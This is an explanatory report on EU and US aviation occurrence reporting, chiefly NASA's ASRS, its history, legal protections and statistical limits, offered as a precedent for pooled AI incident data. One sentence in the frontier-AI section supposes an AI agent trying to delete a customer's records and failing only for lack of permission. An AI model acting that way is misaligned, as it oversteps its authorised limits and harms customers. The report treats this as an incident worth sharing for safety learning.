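# Aviation occurrence reporting in the EU and the US as a precedent for pooled AI incident data

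## Occurrence reports, accident investigations and the comparison with AI

In aviation occurrence reporting, people who work with aircraft, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and ground crews, send short written reports of safety problems to a body that stores and analyses them together. Most of the reports concern events in which nobody was harmed. European Union law requires aviation staff to report certain types of event, and the reports from all member states go into one database, the European Central Repository (ECR). The best-known American system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), is voluntary. NASA has run it since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

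People who worry about AI failures often cite aviation as a precedent. Whether the precedent holds depends on details, starting with a few terms that have narrower meanings in aviation than in everyday speech.

### Accidents, serious incidents and occurrences

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs accident investigation, classifies events by how close they came to harm. An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft takes damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. For an aircraft with people on board, the event must occur between the time anyone boards for the flight and the time everyone has got off. An incident is any other event in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate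 a high probability of an accident.

"Occurrence" is the widest of these terms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs reporting, defines it as any safety-related event that endangers, or could endanger if not corrected, an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026), a set of slides from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides occurrences into accidents, serious incidents, incidents and hazards.

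A fire in an aircraft's galley is an accident if a flight attendant gets a second-degree burn while putting it out, because a burn of that degree counts as a serious injury. If the crew puts the fire out and nobody gets hurt, it is probably a serious incident, since the official list of typical examples includes cabin fires, even those the crew extinguished. If the oven only overheats and the crew switches it off, that is an ordinary incident. If a mechanic finds a frayed wire behind the oven during an overnight check, the wire is also an occurrence, even though nothing happened in flight, because it could have started a fire if nobody had replaced it.

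A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses fall into more than one legal class. *Definition of a serious incident*, from the Swiss accident investigators (STSB), includes near misses between two aircraft among the typical serious incidents, but many milder near misses are classed only as incidents.

### Why a safe industry studies harmless events

Airliners crash too rarely for airlines to learn mainly from crashes. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the trade association of the world's airlines, counts 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. *The Safety Paradox* (2026), by IATA's director of safety, Mark Searle, gives a rate of one accident per 268,703 flights in 2005 and one per 760,000 in 2025. IATA has changed its definition of an accident more than once in recent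 years, so the size of the improvement is approximate, but the accident rate has clearly fallen.

Fatal accidents are rarer still. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives IATA's figure for 2021 to 2025 as one per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, an airline with 500 flights a day would expect one fatal accident in about thirty years. No airline can base its safety work on so few accidents, and even a continent can go a year without one. According to EASA, operators from its member states flew more than 7.3 million commercial flights in 2023 without a fatal accident.

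The aviation industry therefore also studies events less serious than accidents. According to the preamble to the 2014 European Union regulation, incidents and deficiencies that expose a hazard often come before an accident, and systems that only react to accidents have proved of limited use in making flying safer still. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016) presents the same idea as a pyramid, with a few fatal accidents at the top, then accidents with injuries, then incidents, and normal operations at the base. American accident investigators and the FAA cover the top. ASRS covers the far more numerous events in the layer beneath, and received 92,228 reports in 2015.

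The pyramid is based on the assumption that harmless events and crashes share causes, which is often true. A near miss and a collision between two aircraft may differ only by a second or two. But a sector can also collect thousands of reports about a nuisance that would never have killed anyone, and those reports do not help prevent the rare combination of factors that does. A reporting system therefore needs a way to judge how bad each event could have become, as well as a way to count events.

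### Investigating, reporting and recording

Three different activities feed aviation safety, and discussions of AI incidents tend to blur them.

An accident investigation studies one event in depth. Every accident or serious incident in the EU must have a safety investigation, with some exceptions for drones and light aircraft. Each member state has an investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulator. The 2010 EU regulation allows the investigator in charge to enter the site, take control of the flight recorders, question witnesses, request autopsies and obtain records from the manufacturer and the airline. The authority publishes a report on the causes, within twelve months if possible, and usually includes recommendations. Whoever receives a recommendation has 90 days to explain what it has done or will do, or why it will do nothing. The investigation may not assign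 blame or liability, which courts settle separately.

Accident investigation is the most thorough way aviation learns, but it works less well than its reputation suggests. Lampert (2026), in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, reported for Reuters on 12 November 2026 that, according to Searle, final reports appear for only about half of the accidents that states investigate under international rules. These rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. IATA's other figures are slightly higher. *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026), an IATA paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, found completed reports for 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. An earlier Reuters story, which ARY News republished, said that almost half of 268 accidents between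 2018 and 2023 lacked one. These counts cover different sets of accidents, so "half" is approximate, but in each count more than a third of the accidents lack a completed final report.

IATA suggests that the gap is due to too little money, too few trained people, and investigators working inside the ministries or regulators they may have to criticise. The gap also damages the statistics. In its accident update, IATA notes that it has to put a growing number of accidents into a residual category, "Other End State", because the final report is missing or incomplete.

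Occurrence reporting covers many more events than accident investigation, but in less depth. A captain or a mechanic describes in a page or so what happened and perhaps why. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires a report for listed types of event. In the EU, this duty applies to named groups, including aircraft commanders, maintenance staff, controllers and ground handlers, who must report within 72 hours of learning of the event. Voluntary reporting covers anything else people choose to report, including a worry about something that has not yet gone wrong. European employers must offer both channels, while reporting to ASRS in the US is entirely voluntary.

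A single report is weak evidence because it gives one person's view, written soon after the event, and in most cases no investigator will ever visit the scene. Its value comes from comparison with other reports. A crew that misreads an approach chart may have been tired, but if ten crews from six airlines misread the same chart, the problem is more likely to be the chart, and no single airline could have seen the pattern. EASA's procedure reflects this. Poralla explains that a single occurrence should not necessarily become a "safety issue" in the European risk process, and that a candidate has to affect more than one aircraft type, organisation or country, or otherwise reach beyond a single case.

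Automatic recording does not depend on anyone filing a report, so it can capture events that a crew did not notice or preferred not to mention. Aircraft carry flight recorders to help investigators after a crash, and many airlines also download data from ordinary flights and use software to find events such as approaches that were too fast or too steep. These data record precisely what the aircraft did but contain little information about why the crew acted as they did. A pilot can supply that explanation, for example that the controller changed the runway late and the crew was rushing.

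A single event can produce recorder data, an occurrence report and an investigation. Suppose an airliner begins its take-off, the captain sees another aircraft on the runway, and the crew brakes to a stop. The flight recorder has logged the speed and the braking, and the captain must file a report within 72 hours. National investigators will normally open a case too, because an aborted take-off on an occupied runway is on the list of typical serious incidents. The frayed wire behind the oven, by contrast, leads only to the mechanic's report.

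### Taxonomy, exposure and rate

To compare reports from hundreds of organisations, analysts need a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories and fields that describes every report in the same way. Otherwise one airline files an event under "runway incursion", another writes "wrong turn after landing", and a search for one term misses the other. Aviation's common taxonomy, ADREP, comes from ICAO. European authorities apply it through ECCAIRS, the shared software and data format they use to record occurrences and send them to the ECR. The categories supplement the reporter's own words. Connell describes how expert analysts at ASRS read every report and attach fixed codes to it, while keeping the narrative so that readers can find details the codes leave out.

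Counting comes next, and a count on its own misleads. Suppose an airline's staff file 50 reports of some event in a year with 100,000 flights, and 60 reports the next year, when the airline makes 150,000 flights. The count has gone up by a fifth. But the number of flights, which is the exposure (the amount of activity in which the event could have happened), has gone up by half. Dividing the count by the exposure gives the rate:

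- first year: 50 / 100,000 = 5 reports per 10,000 flights
- second year: 60 / 150,000 = 4 reports per 10,000 flights

The rate has fallen by a fifth. Analysts can calculate this change because statistical agencies count flights. For example, Eurostat's routine statistical release *Commercial flights in the EU reach 6.9 million in 2025* (2026) provides a denominator for commercial air traffic in the EU.

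The lower rate does not show that the airline became safer, because a reporting rate depends on both how often events happen and what share of them people report. If the event happened 10 times per 10,000 flights in both years, it happened 100 times in the first year and 150 times in the second. Staff who reported half of the events in the first year and 40% in the second would produce the figures above, with no change in safety. A falling rate can mean that there are fewer dangers or that staff are more afraid of their managers, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. EASA even treats a large number of reports as a possible sign of a good safety culture. The preamble to the 2014 European Union regulation rules out using the exchanged reports as benchmarks of safety performance, understandably, since an airline ranked by its reports would soon have fewer of them.

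Accident rates are more reliable, since airliner accidents are hard to conceal, but they too depend on which accidents each organization counts and how it assigns them to regions. For 2025, ICAO gives a rate of 2.70 accidents per million departures in its European region, while IATA gives 1.30 per million flights for European operators. ICAO counted accidents to larger scheduled aircraft that took place in any of 55 states. IATA groups accidents by the airline's home region, treats the Commonwealth of Independent States as a separate region, and uses its own definition of an accident. Both rates can be correct, but they can't be usefully compared, even after decades of work on common definitions.

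### Frontier AI and the appeal of the aviation model

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Pooled AI incident data would be incident and near-miss reports from several such developers, held in one place and analysed together. A near miss might be an AI agent that tries to delete a customer's records and fails only because it lacks permission. A developer that sees this once may attribute it to a quirk of one product, as the first airline may attribute the misread chart to a tired crew. It would learn more if it knew that two competitors had seen the same thing. Aviation is an attractive precedent because it seems to have solved this problem and to have grown very safe in the meantime. McGregor (2020) made this argument in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, which introduced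 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press and academic accounts of AI failures. He argued that AI companies repeat one another's mistakes because the field has no collective memory, whereas aviation has one and has cut its deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970.

That 81-fold fall is evidence that aviation did something right, but it does little to show which measures were responsible. Engines, navigation, training and regulation improved over the same decades, and McGregor credits the shared records with only part of the gain. McGregor also notes that aviation accidents happen in one well-defined setting, while people can use an intelligent system in any setting. This matters for any attempt to copy aviation's approach. Flights can be counted the same way in Lisbon and Denver, but it is much less clear what the equivalent unit would be for a model that writes code for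 one customer and answers medical questions for another, or who outside the company would count it.

Calls for "an ASRS for AI" therefore leave most of the work undone, even now that legislators have begun to impose some reporting duties on developers. Aviation's systems combine legal duties to report, protection for reporters, a common taxonomy, a known exposure, expert readers, and authorities with the power to act on what those readers find. Some of these features may account for most of the results and others for very little, and each depends on conditions that aviation happens to have. The remaining work is to determine which features produce the results and whether frontier AI has the conditions they need.

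## 1974 to 1976: why the United States gave pilots' reports to NASA

ASRS originated in the crash of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514, a Boeing 727 that flew into a mountain in Virginia on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach but landed safely. TWA did not know about the earlier mistake, although the other airline did.

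### Flight 514

The flight was heading for Washington National Airport, but strong crosswinds had stopped landings there, so the captain diverted to Dulles, west of the city. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, the aircraft was level at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from Dulles when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took 1,800 feet to be the lowest permitted height, and the first officer, who was flying, started down at once.

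The approach chart had two drawings. The plan view, which shows the route from above, gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the way to a point called Round Hill. The profile view, which shows the descent from the side, covered only the last part of the approach and gave 1,800 feet at six miles out. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a later account of the crash, points out that no rule required the two drawings to match. On the way down, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot figure, discussed it with the crew, and decided that their clearance allowed them to go lower. Within minutes the aircraft, flying in cloud, hit the slope of Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet.

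The crew expected the controller to mention any altitude restriction they needed, while the controller considered the crew responsible for their own navigation and therefore for staying clear of the ground. The NTSB gave the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, but traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures. As a contributing factor, it noted that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood air traffic control terms. The FAA had sent its controllers a notice about the problem in December 1970 but cancelled it the following June.

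### The October warning

NTSB does not name the other airline, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies it as United. In January 1974 United set up an internal scheme under which pilots could report safety problems without giving their names. It promised not to punish anyone over a report or volunteer identifying details to outsiders. In October a crew used the scheme to report an approach to runway 12 at Dulles. After landing they had rechecked the chart and realised they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, before Round Hill. The captain had believed that an approach clearance permitted an immediate descent. He had looked at the profile view and overlooked the higher minimum.

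Accounts differ on how close this crew came to crashing. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), they narrowly missed the mountaintop. According to *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting systems, the weather was good, and they saw the mountain and sorted out their mistake. The NTSB mentions neither a near miss nor a sighting of the mountain. It says the crew worked out the error after landing, which is hard to reconcile with the account in *Early Warning*.

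After receiving the report, United contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles. Its representative believed that controllers would from then on issue this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and would watch flights on radar when they had time. United also asked several of its pilots to interpret the chart, and they all did so correctly. It concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and no procedures to change, and sent its crews a notice reminding them to check every minimum altitude before descending.

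According to NASA's briefing, United shared the incident "within company only". That is a little unfair, because the FAA received the information too, as Connell (2017) acknowledges in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. But nobody had a way to pass it from United or the tower to TWA, and whatever the tower had agreed to, Flight 514 received its clearance at 44 miles. Crews had to tell the nearest ground station about faulty navigation equipment, but the FAA had no formal system for reporting an unsafe flight procedure near an airport. United's check of the chart probably made matters worse by making the misreading look like one captain's carelessness.

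Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report some unsafe conditions because they were afraid of punishment. The witnesses asked the FAA for a system that would give immunity to people who reported.

### The FAA tries it alone

The FAA set up such a system before the NTSB had finished its investigation. Its Aviation Safety Reporting Program covered incidents after 30 April 1975. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular that announced it, acknowledges that many incidents might go unreported because the people involved feared enforcement. The FAA therefore offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in an incident if any one of them sent in a written report within five days. The offer did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

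On paper, this protection was more generous than what American pilots have now. But the reports went to an FAA office in Washington, so pilots had to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences and trust it to honour the protection. The form asked for a name and signature, and reporters who wanted anonymity had to tick a box requesting it "to the extent permitted by law".

Pilots had reasons not to trust the FAA with their reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal article, describes an earlier FAA programme that collected reports of near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. Like the 1975 programme, it began with immunity. When the immunity ended after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned the programme because it received too few to be useful. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had withheld or manipulated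 the data from its near-miss work. Much of this comes from pilots' and industry groups that were quarrelling with the FAA in 1979, so it is better evidence of distrust than of misconduct. But distrust alone was enough to undermine a reporting system, and most aviation organisations opposed the 1975 programme.

### The agreement with NASA

The FAA responded to this refusal by turning to NASA. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, among them Charles Billings, who later managed ASRS, had been studying human error in aviation. NASA could not fine pilots or suspend their licences. It also had its own reason to accept. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an account of the system's design, mentions that NASA's research would benefit from a steady supply of reports about human performance.

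The FAA and NASA signed an agreement on 15 August 1975, and from 15 April 1976 reports went to NASA. The FAA would waive penalties and provide most of the money. NASA would receive and analyse the reports and remove identifying details before passing anything on, except where a report concerned a crime or an accident. An advisory committee from industry, consumer groups and government would oversee the arrangement. The aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members, but only after the FAA accepted that the database would not name individual airlines or the make and model of aircraft. This would make a fault peculiar to one aircraft type harder to spot. NASA evidently dropped part of this restriction later, because Connell includes make and model among the data NASA records.

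NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, of which 1,407 contained information relevant to air safety (Billings, Lauber, Funkhouser and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). In that time it sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards and received replies about 108 of them, 70 of which reported that action was under way. According to Eisenbraun, reports increased roughly tenfold when NASA took over.

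Eisenbraun treats that increase as support for immunity, but the comparison points more towards NASA's independence. The 1975 waiver already covered everyone involved, with the same five-day deadline and nearly the same exclusions. The main change in April 1976 was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA. The pilots' and controllers' organisations endorsed the programme at the same time, so the effect of their support cannot be separated from that of NASA's role, though they gave it largely because NASA was in charge. The evidence for immunity comes from the near-miss programme, where reports dried up when the protection ended. Neither case was a controlled experiment, but together they suggest that pilots needed both a promise of protection and someone other than the FAA to hold the reports.

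### Four principles

NASA describes ASRS as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. Each principle answers a particular weakness in what came before.

Reporting is voluntary because the system depends on what people are willing to explain. A legal duty can make a captain disclose that the aircraft was too low, but it is much less effective at getting the captain to admit misreading the chart. In the early years, about 70% of reports in the database contained statements revealing human error. A voluntary system can also take in problems that nobody had thought to put on a mandatory list, such as the wording of an approach clearance in 1974. However, because reporting is voluntary, nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

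Confidentiality addresses reporters' fear of exposure. It differs from anonymity because reporters give their names and telephone numbers so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA then returns that part of the form and keeps no copy. Under the FAA's own programme, reporters had to request anonymity. NASA made it standard for everyone, and also removed the names of companies and other people involved.

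A pilot who trusts NASA never to reveal a report may still fear that the FAA will learn of the event from a controller or a radar recording. Under the non-punitive principle, the FAA therefore also limits the penalties it will impose.

NASA was given the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to run because the FAA had a conflict of interest. The FAA could punish pilots, and it also ran air traffic control, so a report about a confusing clearance was a complaint about the FAA itself. By 1979 an ASRS study had contradicted the FAA's projections of near misses in controlled airspace, and critics suspected that the agency wanted to weaken the system for that reason. ASRS has never been financially independent of the FAA, although NASA pays for its director, according to Connell.

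### What the law protects

American law gives reporters two protections, which people often run together as "immunity".

One rule, section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.25), bars the FAA from using a report submitted to NASA under the programme, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exception is information about accidents or criminal offences, which the programme excludes. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them.

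The other protection is the waiver of penalties, which applies when the FAA has learned of a violation from some other source. The current terms are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular. The FAA will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the person's certificate (the American term for a licence) if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
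- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or a matter that shows the person to lack qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in an enforcement action in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

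The FAA may still investigate and find that the person broke the rules, but it waives the penalty. The waiver does not apply to air traffic controllers covered by a separate FAA reporting programme, and it does not mention revocation, the complete loss of a certificate.

These terms are narrower than the original terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), mainly because of a dispute in 1979. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, wanted to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline was handing out blank forms and telling pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Representative John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report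 existed. Industry groups also objected, and the two sides compromised.

| | FAA programme, 1975 | ASRS, 1976 | ASRS, current terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | FAA | NASA | NASA |
| Deadline | 5 days | 5 days, or notice within 5 days and a full report within 15 | 10 days |
| Whom the waiver covers | Everyone involved | Everyone involved | Only the person who reported |
| Earlier violations | No bar | No bar | A finding in the past five years rules it out |
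| What the FAA waives | Disciplinary action | Disciplinary action | The fine or suspension, but not the finding |

Bond's concern about accountability was reasonable, because a system that excuses anyone who posts a form in time will excuse some people who deserve a penalty. The compromise keeps an incentive to report but prevents pilots from using the protection repeatedly. It also distinguishes honest mistakes from deliberate violations, in a way similar to what European law later called just culture.

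The waiver protects individuals who make a mistake and then report it. A pilot's report does not spare the airline a fine, but the airline does benefit from the ban on use, because the FAA may not rely on the report against anyone. An AI company reporting its own failures would be closer to the airline's position than to the pilot's.

### A pilot in restricted airspace

Suppose a private pilot drifts off course in haze on 1 June and crosses the corner of a restricted area around a military range. A controller sees the aircraft on radar and tells the FAA, which opens a case. If the pilot has not sent NASA a report, the FAA can find a violation and suspend the pilot's certificate for, say, 30 days.

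If the pilot mails NASA a report by 11 June and meets the other conditions, the FAA can still investigate using the same radar data and reach the same finding, but it does not impose the suspension once the pilot produces the receipt that NASA stamped and returned. The FAA never sees the report, so the report could not have started a case if the controller had noticed nothing.

A report posted on 15 June would normally be too late, but if the pilot neither knew of the mistake nor had reason to suspect it until an FAA letter arrived on 8 June, the deadline would be 18 June. A pilot who saw the boundary on the chart and crossed it to save fuel would get no waiver, however promptly they reported it. If the pilot in the first case strayed again three years later, the earlier finding would rule out a second waiver, even though the first mistake had brought no penalty.

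## 1976 to 2026: how NASA turns individual reports into warnings and studies

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million, and NASA said that more than 10,000 usually arrived each month. A few of these reports lead to a warning, and about a fifth enter a database that anyone can search. For the rest, analysts record little more than the kind of event, when and where it happened, and who reported it.

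### From the form to the database

*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021), a briefing by the system's director, describes a crew who found a chart error while descending towards an unfamiliar airport. The chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000. The crew confirmed the error and reprogrammed the flight computer. After their report reached NASA, the chart's publisher issued a correction. The crew of Flight 514 had misunderstood a clearance rather than followed a faulty chart, but the danger to the next crew was much the same. A report like this goes through eight steps.

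**Intake.** Most reports now reach NASA through airlines, many of which run their own voluntary reporting programmes and forward the reports electronically. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement* for the White House budget office, NASA expects up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year: 107,100 (85%) forwarded by airlines, 18,660 submitted through the ASRS website and 240 sent on paper. NASA stamps each report with the date of receipt, which a pilot may later need to claim the penalty waiver.

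**Screening.** Two analysts read every report within five working days, according to NASA's briefing with data to the end of 2023. The figure in NASA's June 2018 briefing was three working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, put each report into a broad category and decide whether it needs full analysis.

The same two readers look for hazards that could soon endanger others, such as a wrong altitude on a chart that other crews are using. NASA can then remove the reporter's identity and send a warning to whoever can fix the problem.

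If two aircraft come too close, both captains and the controller may each send a report. Analysts match these reports and combine them into one record. They matched 20% of reports in this way from 2001 to 2007, according to Connell, and 28% in 2016, according to NASA (2017). Matching stops one event from being counted three times and gives analysts more than one side of a misunderstanding, such as the one between pilots and controllers that led to the crash of Flight 514.

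An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a point, and adds the answers to the record. The call has to happen before NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name. ASRS sometimes follows up more systematically. In 2005, at the FAA's request, it sent extra questionnaires to private pilots who had reported running into bad weather, and got 100 back.

Analysts code the report into the fixed fields of the ASRS taxonomy. One record, for example, lists icing, night, a cargo flight, a climb, a failed flight control computer, "communication breakdown" as a human factor, and an emergency landing as the result, followed by the pilot's own account. Reports that reach this stage also get a final check for coding accuracy.

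When analysts de-identify a report, removing the name is easier than judging which operational details would identify the reporter. Hooey describes this judgment as case-by-case work that needs people who know flying. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace*, the August 2026 issue of the ASRS newsletter CALLBACK, includes one report in which analysts replaced the airport names with "ZZZ1" and "ZZZ2". In another, about a dangerous approach to Teterboro in New Jersey, they kept the airport, the runway and the names of two waypoints because the hazard was specific to that location. Until 1995, analysts also removed the aircraft's make and model, according to the FAA.

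NASA puts the coded record and the narrative in its online database and destroys the original report, both the paper and the electronic copy. After that, neither the FAA nor a court can get the reporter's name from NASA, and NASA cannot ask the reporter any more questions.

### Who reads 126,000 reports

According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, a page of notes for users of the data, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. InvestigateWest, a news organisation, also gave a figure of 20% in an undated interview with Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS. At that time about ten part-time experts reviewed all the reports. "We've been flat-funded since 1997," Connell said. Around 2008 the budget could no longer cover printing and posting the newsletter, which cost nearly $250,000 a year, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* page.

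By 2025 the contract for processing the reports cost about $3 million a year, including $2.84 million for labour. That is roughly $24 a report, which is very little for two expert readings and, in some cases, a phone call and several pages of coding.

NASA doesn't publish how many analysts it currently has, but their combined experience allows a rough estimate. In 2008 they had about 390 years of aviation experience, an average of 35.5 each, which makes 11 people. The 2023 briefing put the total at over 600 years, which is about 17 people if the average has not changed much. NASA received 408 reports per working day in 2023. Reading each one twice meant 816 readings a day, or nearly 50 per analyst, before any coding. That workload helps explain why four in five reports stop at the screening stage.

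The fifth that continues is not a random sample, because analysts choose reports for their safety content and the FAA also pays for complete coverage of some subjects. In 2021 ASRS was fully processing every report about drones, hazardous materials and COVID-19. A large number of drone reports in the database may therefore reflect the FAA's interest in drones as much as the danger from them.

### Warnings and who acts on them

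ASRS can warn about a hazard but has no power to fix it, for example by repainting a runway or grounding an aircraft. NASA sends an Alert Bulletin for an urgent problem, or a For Your Information notice for a less urgent one, to the airport, manufacturer or FAA office concerned. It also discusses selected alerts in a monthly telephone conference with the FAA and others. NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026. From 2014 to 2023, the most common subject was the condition of airport facilities, with 389 of 1,556 alerts, followed by aircraft systems with 295.

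Many of the resulting fixes are small. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed that its painted "X" was hard to make out in bad weather and promised to enlarge it and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern near Chicago and arranged to correct them.

Occasionally a single report leads to a wider investigation. One pilot reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated after light turbulence at 40,000 feet. The aircraft had winglets (upturned wing tips) added after it left the factory. The FAA searched for similar cases, found about 40, and began a formal safety review. The October 1974 report about Dulles should have led to a similar response.

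Connell's 2008 briefing counts what recipients wrote back between 1999 and 2007:

| Reply to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 250 |
| Started action because of the alert, not yet finished | 101 |
| Had already started before the alert arrived | 89 |
| Disputed the facts | 140 |
| Still investigating | 60 |
| Accepted the facts but saw no problem | 51 |
| Had too little information to act | 51 |
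| Received it for information only | 42 |
| Had no jurisdiction | 30 |
| Agreed but could not solve the problem | 28 |
| Total | 842 |

In about 42% of the replies, recipients said the alert had prompted action, whether finished or not. That is a good result for warnings based on unverified accounts, though the 140 disputed alerts show that the accounts are sometimes wrong. But NASA issued 2,159 alerts in those nine years and counted only 842 replies, so it heard nothing about most of the alerts, even if every reply concerned a different one. In the system's first three months, it had received replies about 108 of 130 bulletins. Some recipients who didn't reply in the later period may have fixed the problem, but NASA could not tell.

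Alerts have not kept pace with reports. ASRS issued 342 alerts in 2007, when it received 45,603 reports. Since the end of 2023, it has issued roughly 320 alerts a year while receiving more than twice as many reports as in 2007. The additional reports may mostly describe problems that airlines have already dealt with, or the analysts may have no time to pursue more. The published figures are consistent with either explanation.

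### Answers, studies and the newsletter

On request, ASRS produces "quick response" analyses in two to ten working days, mostly for government bodies such as the FAA, the NTSB and Congress. It had completed 145 by the end of 2023. In one, for the FAA's runway safety office, analysts coded 1,184 incidents of aircraft and vehicles straying onto runways and taxiways at 75 airports over four years.

Anyone can search the public database, and users had run over 420,000 searches by April 2026. ASRS staff also run searches on request. They ran 230 between 2014 and 2023, including 58 for the FAA, 43 for airlines and 34 for the NTSB. Aircraft manufacturers requested only one, though they may well have searched the online database themselves.

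Longer studies are based on a close reading of reports on one subject. In *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events*, Koteskey and Hooey (2024) found 732 records of private, business and air taxi flights that came too close to the ground between January 2021 and July 2024. Analysts had coded human factors as contributing to 653 of them, procedures to 356, and a chart or other publication to 166.

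In one of the records, the crew of a business jet leaving Van Nuys in California had gone over the departure several times and checked the flight computer against the chart. After take-off the chart called for a turn to a heading of 110 degrees. The autopilot turned past it to about 090, and the crew looked back at the chart to see which heading was correct. The controller then warned them that they were too low and told them to climb. The crew concluded that they should have put off the after-take-off checklist and asked the controller at once which heading to fly. A flight recorder would not have supplied that explanation. But a database of people's accounts of their own work will naturally contain a lot of human factors, so the 653 is weaker evidence about causes than it looks.

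CALLBACK is the product most pilots know. It has appeared since 1979 and gets over 1.5 million reads a year. Each monthly issue prints excerpts from reports on one theme. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), the June issue, includes an account of a private pilot who was close to take-off speed when a white pickup truck appeared on the runway against a background of snow. The pilot managed to lift off over it. An airport employee had let the driver onto the runway to look for a hubcap.

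The Teterboro report in the August issue is more troubling. A controller had cleared a jet for an approach when a small aircraft that was not in radio contact crossed its path at the same altitude. The controller begged for somebody to review the approach and added, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." If that is accurate, the people who could change the approach have already been warned, and ASRS can do little more than publish the warning again.

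### The changes NASA credits to ASRS

NASA's anniversary issue of CALLBACK lists larger achievements. The best known is the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from nonessential tasks and conversation during taxi, take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. NASA says ASRS had considerable input into the rule. The issue also credits ASRS with a key part in developing crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge a captain's mistakes. It links ASRS, too, to the beginnings of the system that warns pilots of a possible collision.

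The evidence for these claims is thin, because they appear in a celebratory newsletter that cites no documents and does not identify which reports or studies led to which decision. ASRS plausibly contributed to the 1981 rule, since it had by then collected five years of accounts from distracted crews. But the rule also had origins in the crash of an Eastern Air Lines DC-9 near Charlotte in September 1974. The NTSB had already criticised the idle conversation in that cockpit, and the FAA might have written the rule because of that accident alone.

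NASA also traces a smaller change to ASRS. Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying" and now use "pilot monitoring", which describes what that pilot does. It is unclear whether the new term has prevented a crash, and the anniversary issue concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

The link between ASRS reports and safety changes is therefore clearest for the least dramatic changes, such as when an airport writes back that it will move a painted X because of an alert. ASRS was one of several influences on the rules that may have saved many lives.

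### Why more reports can mean fewer events

Counting ASRS reports of distraction before and after 1981 can't show whether the sterile cockpit rule reduced distraction, because nobody knows what share of events people report, and that share can change enough to hide a real improvement. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 20% of the cases, so ASRS gets 200 reports. Over the next few years, better equipment cuts the number of events to 800, while an easier form raises the share that pilots report to 40%. ASRS now gets 320 reports, 60% more than before, even though events have fallen by 20%.

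The share varies between professions. A private pilot who has entered restricted airspace may lose a licence for a month and has a strong reason to send NASA a form. A mechanic who finds a worn part and replaces it has much less reason. The monthly figures for 2026 reflect these differences as well as the number of people in each job:

| Reports received, 2026 | February | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|
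| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 4,965 | 5,792 |
| General aviation pilots | 1,418 | 1,579 | 1,896 |
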